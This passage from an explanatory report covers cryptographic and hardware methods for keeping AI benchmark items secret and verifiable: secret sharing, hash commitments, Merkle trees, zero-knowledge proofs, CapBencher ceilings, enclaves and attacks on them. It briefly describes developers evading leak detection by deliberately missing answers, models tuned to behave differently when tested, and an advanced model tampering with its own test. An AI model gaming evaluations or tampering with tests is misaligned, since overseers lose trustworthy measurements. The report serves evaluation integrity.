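5. Years later, holders 1 and 3 compare their shares. Moving from x = 1 to x = 3 adds the random number twice, and 5 − 10 is −5, which has the same remainder as 6. The random number is therefore 3, and holder 1 subtracts it from 10 to get the key, 7.

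Holder 2 knows only that the key plus twice the random number leaves a remainder of 2. For every possible key from 0 to 10, exactly one random number makes this true, so Holder 2's share alone reveals nothing about the key.

To require t holders, the institute uses a curve with t − 1 random numbers:

share(x) = key + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹, as a remainder after division by a prime p

If any three of the five holders can recover the key, the curve is a parabola, because three points are enough to determine one. A real key has about 77 digits and the prime p is larger than the key, but a share still fits on a sheet of paper in a safe.

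### How likely is the key to get lost?

Suppose each holder independently has a 20% chance of being lost within ten years, because a person dies, an office closes or someone throws away an envelope. If any three of five holders can recover the key, it becomes unrecoverable once three are lost. The chance of losing exactly three is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 5.1%. Adding the chances of losing four (0.6%) and five (0.03%) gives about a 6% chance of losing the key within ten years.

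If the institute required all five holders to act, losing any one of them would mean losing the key. The chance that all five survive is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so splitting the key this way would raise the risk of losing the test from 20% with a single holder to 67%.

Even cryptographers have lost a key they needed. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) used Helios, an electronic voting system, for its 2025 election. Three trustees each held part of the key for decrypting the votes. Decryption required all three, so that no two could conspire to read individual votes or decide the result. IACR (2025) announced on 21 November that one trustee had irretrievably lost their part through "an honest but unfortunate human mistake", so nobody could count the votes.

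The IACR cancelled the election and started a new one the same day. It also said it would adopt a system that needs only two of three trustees, and give trustees written instructions. The failure delayed the IACR by about a month. An institute that lost its reserve set would have to write new items, which would lack the old set's ten years of secrecy.

### Do more holders mean more leaks?

A reader commenting on Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, objected that the new system lets any two trustees conspire, which the old one was meant to prevent. More generally, every additional holder is another person someone could bribe, hack or trick.

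The same arithmetic can test this objection. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of leaking their share within ten years, again independently. The key leaks if enough shares leak to recover it:

| Who can recover the key | Chance that it is lost | Chance that it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of five (each has the whole key) | 0.03% | 41% |
| Any two of three | 10% | 2.8% |
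| All three of three | 49% | 0.1% |
| Any two of five | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| Any three of five | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Any four of five | 26% | 0.05% |
| All five of five | 67% | 0.001% |

The objection is right about full copies, and also about adding holders while the number who must act stays the same. Giving the whole key to five people instead of one raises the chance of a leak from 10% to 41%. Requiring any two of five holders to act, instead of any two of three, nearly triples the chance of a leak. If each holder's chance of leaking were above about 13%, a two-of-five arrangement would leak more often than a single holder.

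But requiring three of five shares protects against both loss and leaks better than a single holder does, as long as each holder is more likely than not to keep the share and to keep it secret. It also answers the reader's complaint about the IACR. Another reader suggested this arrangement, under which no two trustees can conspire and the votes survive even if two lose their shares.

These figures understate the risk if one event can affect several holders. A shared password manager could fail for all five, and a developer determined to get the items would approach every holder. If such an event had a 5% chance of exposing all the shares, the chance of a leak under the three-of-five scheme would rise from 0.9% to 5.8%. Choosing holders with different employers, funders and storage would then protect the items better than adding a sixth holder.

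The estimated losses are too pessimistic if the institute keeps in touch with its holders. A holder with a 20% chance of failing over ten years has about a 2.2% chance of failing in any one year. If the institute checks every January that each holder still has a share, and replaces any who do not, the key is lost only if three holders fail in the same year. The chance of that happening within ten years is about 0.1%, instead of 5.8%. To replace a holder, the institute can split the key again with new random numbers, with help from the remaining holders. Everyone must then destroy their old shares, because any three of them would still open the deposit.

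Secret sharing cannot enforce the conditions for a release. Any three holders can open the deposit even if the institute has not closed, so each should sign an agreement that lists those conditions. In Shamir's basic method, the whole key exists on one computer while the institute splits it and again when the holders recover it. That computer should be offline. After recovering the key, the holders should encrypt whatever remains secret with a new one.

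Splitting the key does not protect the 250 working items, because the institute needs them for every evaluation and its staff must be able to open them without calling three outsiders. But the institute may not need the 50 reserve items until the tenth year. If it keeps no other readable copy of those, even its director cannot open them early.

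## What can a cryptographic commitment prove about a hidden test?

When the institute unlocks its reserve set in the tenth year, outsiders will not be able to tell, without further evidence, whether the 50 items are the ones it locked away in the first. The staff could have swapped in easier items to raise the score of a donor's model. To show that no items were swapped, the institute can publish a commitment in the first year. A commitment is a short value that fixes hidden data without revealing it.

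### Sealing a file with a hash

The usual tool is a hash function, a public calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string. One common function, SHA-256, always produces 256 bits, or 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. The institute could use it like this:

1. It puts the items, answer key and scoring rules into one file.
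2. It adds a salt, which is a long random number that it keeps secret.
3. It calculates the hash of the file and salt together, and publishes only the hash.
4. Years later, it reveals the file and the salt. Anyone can calculate the hash again and compare it with the published one.

The commitment has to be binding, meaning the institute cannot find a different file with the same hash. Such files exist because there are more possible files than hashes. But finding any two files that share a SHA-256 hash should take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer can make.

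A commitment also has to be hiding, meaning that the hash doesn't help anyone work out the contents. An answer key to ten questions with four options each has only 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible versions, so without a salt, a laptop could hash them all in about a second and see which one matches. With a 256-bit salt, an attacker would have to guess the salt too.

The published hash of each page of accounts and its answer needs a salt, even though nobody could guess a whole page. A company that had recorded the page in its logs would only have to guess the line number, so it could try all 40 lines and see which one matched an unsalted hash. The institute should keep the salt in its escrow deposit, because nobody can open the commitment without it.

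### Proving the date

A hash on the institute's own website is poor evidence of when the institute made it, because the staff can edit the page. The institute can instead send the hash to a timestamping service, which adds the date and signs both with a digital signature that anyone can check. Readers then have to trust that the service is honest and that nobody steals its signing key.

An older solution is to publish the hash in a newspaper. From 1995, a company called Surety printed a hash each week among the small ads in The New York Times. Anyone faking an old hash would have to alter copies of the paper in libraries all over the world. Both methods are cheap enough for the institute to use together.

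The institute should also name one place where all its commitments will appear. Otherwise, it could write ten versions of the test, commit to each in a different obscure place, and reveal only the one that gave the results it wanted.

### One value for 300 items

To check a hash of the whole file, people need the whole file. But the institute plans to release 100 items in the fifth year and keep the rest secret. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, lets it reveal items one at a time:

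1. The institute numbers the items from 1 to 300 and hashes each one together with its number and its own salt.
2. It joins the 300 hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 150.
3. It repeats this to get 75, 38, 19, 10, 5, 3, 2 and finally 1. If a row has an odd number of hashes, it pairs the last one with a copy of itself.
4. It publishes the final hash, called the root.

To prove that item 137 belonged to the original set, the institute reveals the item, its salt and nine other hashes, one for each round of pairing that reduces the 300 item hashes to a single root. An auditor hashes the item with its salt, combines the result with the first of the nine hashes, hashes again, and repeats this with the remaining eight. If the final result equals the published root, the item was in the original set. The nine hashes reveal nothing useful about the other items, because each item has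 its own secret salt. The institute cannot substitute a more favorable item when asked for item 137, because each item's number was hashed along with it.

With 300 items, the institute could publish every hash, which would fill a few pages. The root is more convenient for a newspaper ad, and the method also works for much larger sets. With a million items, each proof would need only 20 hashes.

### Opening 45 items by lot

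Items that haven't changed since the first year may still have been faulty from the start. Outsiders can check their quality if the institute opens a random sample. The sample must be drawn after the institute publishes the root, and neither the institute nor the auditor should control the draw. For example, they could agree in advance to feed the next national lottery result into a public program that picks 45 numbers between 1 and 300.

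Suppose 15 of the 300 items, or 5%, have a wrong answer in the key. Each opened item has a 95% chance of being sound, so the chance that all 45 are sound is about 0.95⁴⁵, or 10%. The audit therefore has about a 90% chance of finding at least one faulty item. The exact figure is 92%, because the program never picks the same item twice.

| Items opened | 1% faulty | 5% faulty | 10% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
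| 10 | 10% | 41% | 66% |
| 45 | 39% | 92% | over 99% |
| 100 | 71% | over 99% | over 99% |

If the reviewers find nothing wrong with the 45 items, they can be 95% confident that no more than 17 of the 300 are faulty. This assumes that they recognise every faulty item they check, but FrontierMath's second reviewers probably missed most of its errors. If the institute's reviewers caught only half of the faulty items they checked, the chance of finding an error in the 45 would fall from 92% to about 70%.

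Once the institute publishes the opened items, anyone can train on them, so it would have to replace them. At the $4,000 an item assumed earlier, replacing 45 items would cost $180,000. The institute could save this money by using the lottery to pick the 100 items that it will release anyway in the fifth year. Opening 100 items instead of 45 would make the audit more thorough, but readers would have to wait five years for it. The institute could instead show 45 items to one auditor in its own office. The items would stay usable, but readers would have to trust the auditor.

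### What the institute could still fake

The root stays the same whether or not somebody has copied the items, so it isn't evidence against a leak. The root also doesn't show how the institute chose the items. The staff could write 1,000 pages, run a donor's model on all of them and commit to the 300 on which it did best. An audit of 45 pages would then find all of them excellent. The institute could remove some of this suspicion by committing to all 1,000 pages before testing any model and then choosing the 300 by lottery.

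A commitment to the test questions does not prevent the institute from reporting 82% for a model that scored 70%. The institute can make such misreporting harder by also committing to each model's full answers as soon as the test ends. When it retires 100 items, it releases them with the models' answers, which anyone can then mark again. This would expose false marking on those items, but not answers that the institute had invented or taken from another model. If a model's weights are public, outsiders can check for this by running the model on the released items.

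The institute should release only the answers to retired items. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) stored a hash in place of each question from a restricted benchmark, but its files still contained question text because the models had restated the questions in their reasoning. A search before publication, using hashes of short stretches of the benchmark's text, found 5,669 matches in 198 files. A custodian can run the same search on anything it plans to release.

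### First Proof's encrypted answers

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) publicly tested AI systems on ten questions from their own mathematical research, whose solutions they had not yet released. They posted the solutions in encrypted form on 5 February 2026 and in readable form on 13 February. In between, anyone could try the questions with any AI system.

Anyone who had saved the encrypted file could check that the mathematicians had not changed their solutions after seeing the AI systems' attempts. There was a real temptation to make such changes, since Tamara Kolda, who wrote the tenth question, thought the best AI solution was better than her own.

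Encryption alone does not always bind organisers to one text. With some common methods, a skilled cheat can build a file that decrypts to two different texts under two different keys. Organisers who encrypt their answers should also publish a salted hash of the readable text.

The encrypted file could not show that the solutions were new. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that in the team's own trials, AI models gave correct proofs for only the ninth and tenth questions. A nearly identical proof for the ninth already existed, and Kolda later found the main idea for the tenth in an older paper. A sketch of a proof for the first question had been on its author's website, but the models could not fill in the gaps.

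Outsiders also could not tell how much people had helped the model. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a week of work with an unreleased model. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI withdrew its claim about one of its ten solutions but still believed that at least five were probably correct.

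For the second batch, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers kept the problems secret and ran the AI systems themselves. They recruited 30 mathematicians to grade the proofs without knowing which system had written them. At least one of the four systems solved seven of the ten problems. The organisers had tested candidate problems only on models available with zero data retention, which ruled out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one of the systems they later tested. They therefore relied on custody and provider promises for secrecy, much as the accounts institute does.

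In the third batch, in October, the best system solved nine problems and GPT-6 Astra, used directly, solved seven. First Proof (2026) reports that both totals were two higher than in the previous batch and describes this as an improvement. That is plausible, but with only ten problems in each batch, a difference of two would often occur by chance. The permitted length of the human solutions had also risen from eight pages to twelve. Because First Proof uses each question only once, it has no anchor items to distinguish better models from easier problems.

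*QuArch* (2025), a test of knowledge about computer design, uses encryption for a more modest purpose, to help keep readable answers out of web crawls and training data. Approved users get the answers as encrypted files, which the scoring program decrypts only in the computer's memory. This won't stop a determined user from reading the answers, because the program needs the key to work, so QuArch also has a hidden set for its official leaderboard.

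### Proving an answer without showing it

*P4Bench*, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, publishes the problems and hides the answers. When a company's model solves a problem, the company publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which is data that convinces others that the company has a correct answer but reveals nothing else about the answer.

The method needs problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. P4Bench uses two kinds. The first is the discrete logarithm, such as finding the exponent x for which 2ˣ leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 11. The answer is 6, because 2⁶ is 64, and 64 is 5 × 11 + 9. With large numbers, finding the exponent can take a computer impractically long, but checking it is quick. The second kind is finding values for many true-or-false variables that together satisfy a long list of conditions.

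The proofs are zk-SNARKs, which are short and need no conversation between the two sides. *Evaluate and Guard the Wisdom of Crowds* (2023) describes the three stages of such a system:

1. **Setup.** Someone writes the checking rule as a fixed series of simple calculations and generates public settings for it.
2. **Prove.** The company combines the settings, the public problem and its secret answer into a proof.
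3. **Verify.** Anyone can check the proof using only the settings and the problem.

Someone with a correct answer can always produce a valid proof (completeness), and someone without one has almost no chance of doing so (soundness). The proof reveals nothing about the answer except that it is correct (zero knowledge). In some systems, anyone who secretly keeps the random numbers from the setup can forge proofs, so participants have to trust whoever ran the setup.

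Zhao and colleagues report that their test separates frontier models well and that making and checking the proofs is practical. The public can verify the results without trusting a custodian, which is impossible with an ordinary private set. But a valid proof shows only that the company has the answer, and it could have found that answer with conventional software, which is very good at both kinds of problem. The company can also train its next model on its own answers, though competitors cannot see them. Because a program can generate new problems of either kind on demand, the organisers have less need to protect the old ones.

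The accounts test could not work this way. No formula can recognise the wrong line on a page, so checking an answer requires the answer key. But if the institute had committed to the key separately, it could use a zero-knowledge proof for its own marking, to prove this statement: "I have a key that matches the hash published in 2026, and these answers agree with it on 200 of 250 items." The proof would only involve calculating a hash and comparing 250 pairs of numbers, which is a small task for zero-knowledge systems.

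This would rule out dishonest marking, but not answers that came from a different model. To rule those out too, the proof would have to cover every calculation the model made. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* notes that such proofs add a lot of computing. Enclaves add less, but they require trust in the hardware's maker.

### A ceiling that honest models cannot beat

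*CapBencher* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, 2026), another ICML 2026 method, makes overfitting visible in the score itself. It rewrites each question to have several correct answers, then randomly picks one as the only answer that earns the point.

On the accounts test, a model might be told to find the number of the wrong line and then add or subtract one. If the wrong line is 17, both 16 and 18 are valid answers. The institute tosses a coin once to choose between them, records 18 as the only answer that scores, and never changes it. Even a model that finds every wrong line has an expected score of only 50%, because it has to guess the tosses. A model that scores well above 50% has probably learned the tosses, either from a leaked key or from repeated scores.

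Ishida and colleagues trained several families of open models on leaked versions of such tests. The models' scores rose above the ceiling, and larger models needed fewer passes through the leaked data to exceed it. Scores also rose above the ceiling when the researchers leaked the questions in English and tested the models in other languages.

They also simulated repeated scoring, starting with three models that scored between 39.9% and 41.0% on a mathematics test with a 50% ceiling. A program repeatedly blended the three, using only the overall score to decide which blends to keep, and ended with one that scored 56.5%. Even perfect mathematics would not explain that result, so the blend must have fitted the coin tosses. This is unusually direct evidence that scores alone can cause overfitting, because on an ordinary test the extra points could have come from better mathematics.

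The ICML summary of *CapBencher* says that a model above the ceiling is "almost certainly relying on leaked answers". That is too strong for a model just above the 50% ceiling, since a perfect model with no leaked answers has nearly an even chance of exceeding it. On 250 items, such a model would get 139 (55.6%) or more right about 4% of the time. A custodian that tests dozens of models should set a higher threshold. At 150 correct answers (60%), a perfect model would trigger a false alarm about once in 1,000 tests.

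A moderate leak may not trigger the alarm at all. If a model can solve a share s of the items and has memorised the chosen answers to a share m, its expected score is

m + (1 − m) × s/2

A model that can solve 80% of the items must have memorised about 26% of the answers to reach 139 of 250, while a model that can solve all of them needs to have memorised only 11%. The alarm therefore becomes more sensitive as models improve, which is useful because comparing public and hidden scores becomes less informative near 100%. But a dishonest developer that knew the answers could deliberately get some wrong to stay just below the ceiling.

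The coin tosses also make scores less precise. To estimate how many wrong lines a model really found, a reader has to double its score, which also doubles that score's sampling error. For a model that finds 80% of the wrong lines, the standard error on 250 items rises from 2.5 points to 6.2. The institute would get the same precision from an ordinary test of about 42 items. Ishida and colleagues report a similar increase for a well-known mathematics test, from 1.1 points to 2.7, and consider it small compared with the usual gap between generations of frontier models. That judgment is reasonable for large tests but not for one with 250 items.

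A custodian that marks the answers itself can avoid this loss. The institute knows the true line, so it can give the point for either 16 or 18, publish that score, and privately count how often the model matched the coin toss. The published score would then keep its full precision, and the private count could still reveal a leaked key. However, the published scores would no longer depend on the coin tosses, so the count could not detect a developer that was overfitting to those scores.

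Neither version detects the leak that worries the institute most, in which a company records the questions and pays accountants to solve them. The company then learns every wrong line but none of the coin tosses, so its next model could find all the wrong lines without scoring above 50% on the tosses.

### How hash functions age

A commitment that has to last ten years depends on a hash function that may be broken sooner. MD5, a popular hash function from 1992, lasted 12 years before researchers produced two files with the same hash. In 2007 Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger prepared 12 documents with the same MD5 hash, each naming a different winner of the next US presidential election. They then published the hash as a commitment to their prediction. A custodian could use the same trick to commit to an easy test and a hard one at once.

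SHA-1 dates from 1995, and in 2017 researchers at Google and a Dutch institute published the first known pair of different files with the same SHA-1 hash. SHA-256 dates from 2001, and nobody has publicly produced such a pair for it.

A pair of this kind does less damage to old commitments than to new ones, because the cheat has to prepare both files before publishing the hash. If someone learned to make SHA-256 pairs in 2033, the institute still could not replace the test it had sealed in 2026. It would need a second file to match a hash that was already fixed, which is much harder and which nobody can do in practice even for MD5. But readers would have to be sure that the hash dated from 2026, so the timestamp would matter more than before.

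The institute should still renew its commitment when the first serious attack appears. It would combine the original file, salt and timestamp, hash them with a newer function, and get a new timestamp for the result. When it revealed the file, the contents would have to match both hashes. Suppose someone found a way in 2035 to make a different file match an old SHA-256 hash. A renewal from 2033 would show that the institute had fixed the file before anyone could do that, but a renewal from 2036 would not, because the institute could have replaced the file first.

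It could also publish two hashes from the start, one made with SHA-256 and one with SHA-3, which has a very different design. To cheat, it would then need two different files that shared both hashes. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, gives similar advice about encryption. It encourages combining methods that rest on different mathematics and designing systems so that any one method can be replaced quickly.

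Keeping the contents hidden is easier than keeping the commitment binding. If the salt is 512 bits long, twice the length of the hash, then for almost any test someone might imagine, a vast number of salts would give the published hash. Even a computer that could try every possibility could not tell which test was the real one. By contrast, anyone who has saved a copy of an encrypted file can read it once the key leaks or the encryption fails. First Proof's encryption had to hold for only eight days, but a custodian with a ten-year secret should publish a hash and keep the encrypted items off the web.

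### The discoveries of late 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published an attack, found by its AI, on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack exploits the special algebraic structure of certain lattices and works only when they are far larger than the ones in use. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest standard versions. The attack does not affect test items sealed with SHA-256 or encrypted with AES, the usual method for encrypting stored files, because neither uses lattices.

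A second announcement is harder to assess. On 2 December, three US government bodies said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the government will not name the systems.

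In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, which computers use to agree on secret keys and sign data, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. His summary does not mention hash functions or AES. If he is right, the institute's hashes are safe, and so is a deposit encrypted with AES under a key that its holders keep on paper. But outsiders cannot be certain until the government names the affected systems.

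Weak elliptic curves would still cause a custodian trouble in several places:

- **Timestamps.** If the service signed with such a curve, someone could later forge a signature dated 2026. A newspaper notice would still be good evidence, and the institute could get a second timestamp with a newer kind of signature.
- **Questions sent to an API.** Many internet connections use these curves to agree on a key. Someone who records the traffic now could read the questions later, and Valsorda quotes the US National Security Agency's warning that adversaries already collect encrypted data for this purpose. According to Ryan, most web servers and browsers now support ML-KEM, a replacement designed to resist quantum computers, so the institute should check that its connections use it.
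- **Keys sent to holders.** If the institute emailed the shares of its key under elliptic-curve encryption, a thief with enough of those emails could open the deposit. A single share would still reveal nothing, however powerful the thief's computer.
- **Zero-knowledge proofs.** Groth16, which *Evaluate and Guard the Wisdom of Crowds* calls the most widely used system of its kind, relies on elliptic curves. Someone who could break them could forge a proof of a score.

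The institute should fix these problems without rushing. Ryan warned users of lattice cryptography that they were more likely to lose secrets through a mistake while hurriedly changing keys than through the new attack. A small institute changing the key to its only reserve set could similarly lock itself out, so it should test the new copy before destroying the old one. A new key protects only the copies the institute makes after the change. If someone has already copied the old deposit and can open it, the institute's only remedy is to write new items.

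## Can a test be run without either side seeing the other's secrets?

The institute can now prove that its items have not changed, but it still has to send them to a closed model's owner in readable form. Bucknall and colleagues point out that monitoring complicates this mutual privacy problem. The owner doesn't need the pages of accounts, but it may want to check the institute's use of its model for misuse, which would reveal them.

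A neutral organisation could receive both the model and the items, run the test and report the score. Bucknall and colleagues expect model owners to resist this, because they would give up some control. An organisation holding the weights of several leading models would also attract thieves. An enclave could replace that organisation with a locked computer.

### How an enclave shows what it is running

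A customer who distrusts the operator of a machine wants it to hide the data and to prove which software is handling them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how an enclave does both:

1. The manufacturer burns a unique secret number into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from it, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
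2. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops.
3. As the software loads, each layer calculates a hash of the next one before handing over control. These hashes are called measurements.
4. The chip signs a report that lists the measurements. This is the attestation. It includes a public key that the enclave has just created, and a random number chosen by the customer, which shows that nobody is replaying an old report.
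5. The customer compares the measurements with the ones it expects. If they all match, it encrypts its data for that enclave and sends them.

A measurement shows only that the enclave is running some fixed piece of software. To learn what the software does, the customer needs the source code and a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same file and therefore the same hash. The customer can compile the code or rely on someone else who has. If the operator has substituted another program, one honest person can expose the substitution by compiling the code and publishing the different hash.

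Nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's own firmware, so customers have to trust the chipmaker for those. They can at least refuse outdated versions, because the report identifies the version.

Attestation doesn't show that the software is harmless. A program that emailed every test item to the model's owner could have a valid attestation, so both sides have to read the code first. That is easy when two people want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances, because they can agree on a few lines of code that compare two numbers, print the answer and delete everything. It is harder in an AI test, where the owner may want to hide the code that runs the model and the evaluator may want to hide its marking method.

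Trask and colleagues avoid this problem by letting each side black out parts of its code. The enclave checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, such as adding two tables of numbers, and none of these functions can send data out. The other side doesn't learn what the hidden code calculates, but it knows the code cannot leak its data.

### Seven steps to a double-blind evaluation

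The procedure uses PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined:

1. The owner gathers the model's weights and code, the evaluator gathers its items and marking code, and they agree to work together.
2. One side starts and pays for an enclave on a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each side requests an attestation and checks it.
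4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock model or test for the other to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its real model or items, along with its code, blacking out parts if it wishes.
6. Each side reads the visible code and the enclave's statement about the hidden parts, and approves the run.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one side or both, as they agreed.

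Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary model in August 2026, as Isaac, Messing and Lum report in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The first evaluator was AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing. It used prompts from the reserve set of MLCommons' AILuminate, which no model had processed before, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The test ran in Google's cloud, in an enclave with one Nvidia H100 GPU and an Intel processor. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the replies, which its staff then judged.

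Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts, which were meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google could not see either evaluator's prompts or the replies, and that neither evaluator could see the model's weights.

Trask and colleagues do not report the number of prompts or the results. They put the computing overhead below 5%, but they take that figure from Nvidia's engineers and report no measurement of their own.

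An earlier trial, in 2024, used only public material. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe how OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute to test GPT-2, an old open model, on five rows of a biology dataset. The evaluator could see the model's whole architecture. With everyone on one call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which only 1 minute and 11 seconds went to moving the files and running the code.

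### What AVERI had to take on trust

The 2026 pilot did not fully follow its own procedure, and AVERI knowingly accepted this. Rewriting Gemini to use only functions from open-source libraries would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's code was neither open to inspection nor limited to the agreed list.

Outsiders also could not reproduce the enclave's operating system exactly. Google publishes the source code and expected measurements, but each build includes private signing keys. And the evaluators relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation report.

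Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud, wrote the code that AVERI could not read and vouched for the enclave. The pilot was still a large improvement on an API for an evaluator worried about accidental leaks, because its prompts never entered an ordinary log, from which they might have ended up in training data. An evaluator who thought Google might deliberately read the prompts would have much less reason for confidence. The phrase "cryptographic guarantees", used by Trask and colleagues, describes the method at its best more than it describes this pilot.

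The method also has to work for much larger models. The pilot used an H100 GPU, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 H100s, and the enclaves would have to exchange data securely. The team that ran the 2024 trial warned that the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal details of the model.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could stop an advanced model from tampering with its own test, because any change to the software would change its hash. But they say the enclave measures software as it loads, so it would need a further check to detect later changes.

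### Attacks for under $1,000

An enclave's security guarantees depend on a key in the chip staying secret. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract it. Their attack, described in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), required less than $1,000 of equipment, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of attack. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, which would let an attacker sign a report for an enclave that doesn't exist. The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI software with no protection. An evaluator deceived in this way would see a valid report and send its test items to a machine whose operator could read them.

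Two other attacks had appeared only weeks earlier (The Hacker News, 2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel says it cannot fix the weakness in current processors with an update. Intel and AMD don't count physical attacks among the threats their enclaves protect against, so customers have to trust whoever runs the building. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) says that an attacked machine's protections can no longer be trusted, whichever of the three chipmakers supplied them.

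More weaknesses followed in 2026:

| Source | What the attack affects | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop* | Intel and AMD enclaves, with physical access | Interference with protected machines and, on Intel's, forged attestations |
| XCA's *Mior* (2026) | AMD enclaves, using software alone | Reading protected memory and forging attestations |
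| *SKYFALL* | AMD enclaves, using software alone | Recovering data from protected machines |
| SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) | Connections to enclaves | Diverting data to another machine after a genuine attestation |

The pilot used the Intel technology that De Meulemeester and colleagues attacked, and the 2024 trial used the AMD technology that XCA attacked. The last weakness in the table exists because attestation identifies the software but not where it runs. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tried seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented the diversion.

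These attacks undermine the assumption, made by Trask and colleagues, that a cloud company would have to collude with the chipmaker to break an enclave. A company that controls the building could mount the physical attacks on its own. In the pilot, that company was Google, which also owned the model, so an evaluator in this arrangement relies on Google's honesty as well as on mathematics. There is no evidence that Google has mounted such an attack, and a rogue employee would have to tamper with a server in a guarded data centre.

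The accounts institute could ask to use a cloud company that doesn't build AI models. The model's owner might refuse, because the same attack would let that company steal the weights. At $4,000 each, the institute's 300 items cost $1.2 million, while Bucknall and colleagues say the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train. The owner has more to lose, so it will probably insist on choosing the building. As a compromise, both sides could approve a list of individual processors in a building that a third company guards. Chuang and colleagues say that some blockchain projects are introducing such checks.

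### Using cryptography alone

Secure multi-party computation doesn't require either side to trust a chip. Suppose the institute has the number 5 and the model's owner has 4, and they want the sum without revealing either number. The institute splits 5 into two random-looking parts, 8 and −3, keeps the 8 and sends the −3. The owner splits 4 into 6 and −2, sends the 6 and keeps the −2. The institute now adds 8 and 6 to get 14, and the owner adds −3 and −2 to get −5. These add up to 9. Real systems work with remainders, as in Shamir's method, so that a single part reveals nothing. Multiplication and other operations require the two computers to exchange more messages, and a language model performs an enormous number of such operations.

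Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, compared this method with an enclave and with a trusted third party. They used Llama-2-7B, a small open model, and a test of 5,153 passages in which the model has to supply the last word:

| Method | Time per passage | Data sent for the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | 0.053 seconds | 26 gigabytes |
| Enclave | 0.054 seconds | 26 gigabytes |
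| Cryptography | 12.3 seconds | 199,000 gigabytes |

The enclave took only 1% longer than the unprotected machine, which supports Nvidia's figure, although a much smaller language model, BERT, took 18% longer.

Rajore and colleagues call the overhead of the cryptography "tractable", and it is for a small model that supplies one word. For each passage, their two machines exchanged about 39 gigabytes of messages over a very fast connection. Over an ordinary office line of one gigabit per second, the messages would take about five minutes per passage, or 21 hours for 250 passages. Testing a current model this way would be impractical, because it may write thousands of words of reasoning before it finds the incorrect line on a page of accounts, and every word requires another pass through the model.

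Cryptography also requires both sides to know the model's architecture, which owners often hide. The fastest systems rely on both sides to run the agreed program faithfully, though slower ones do not.

### Is it the model that customers use?

None of this prevents an owner from submitting a special version of its model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars used software to recognise emissions tests and behave differently during them. An AI company wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls which model is tested.

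Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to connect the tested model with the one on sale:

1. If the model is too big for the enclave, a first enclave compresses it and certifies that the small version came from the large one.
2. Another enclave runs the test. It signs a statement containing the hashes of the model, the items and the marking code, together with the result, and publishes this in a public log.
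3. When a customer uses the model, an enclave checks that the model's hash is the one in the log. It attaches the test result to a signed record of the customer's prompt and the reply.

They built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B and gave it 500 prompts from each of three public tests. It ran on ordinary processors without a GPU, and the cost was high:

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
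|---|---|---|
| Enclave, no GPU | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

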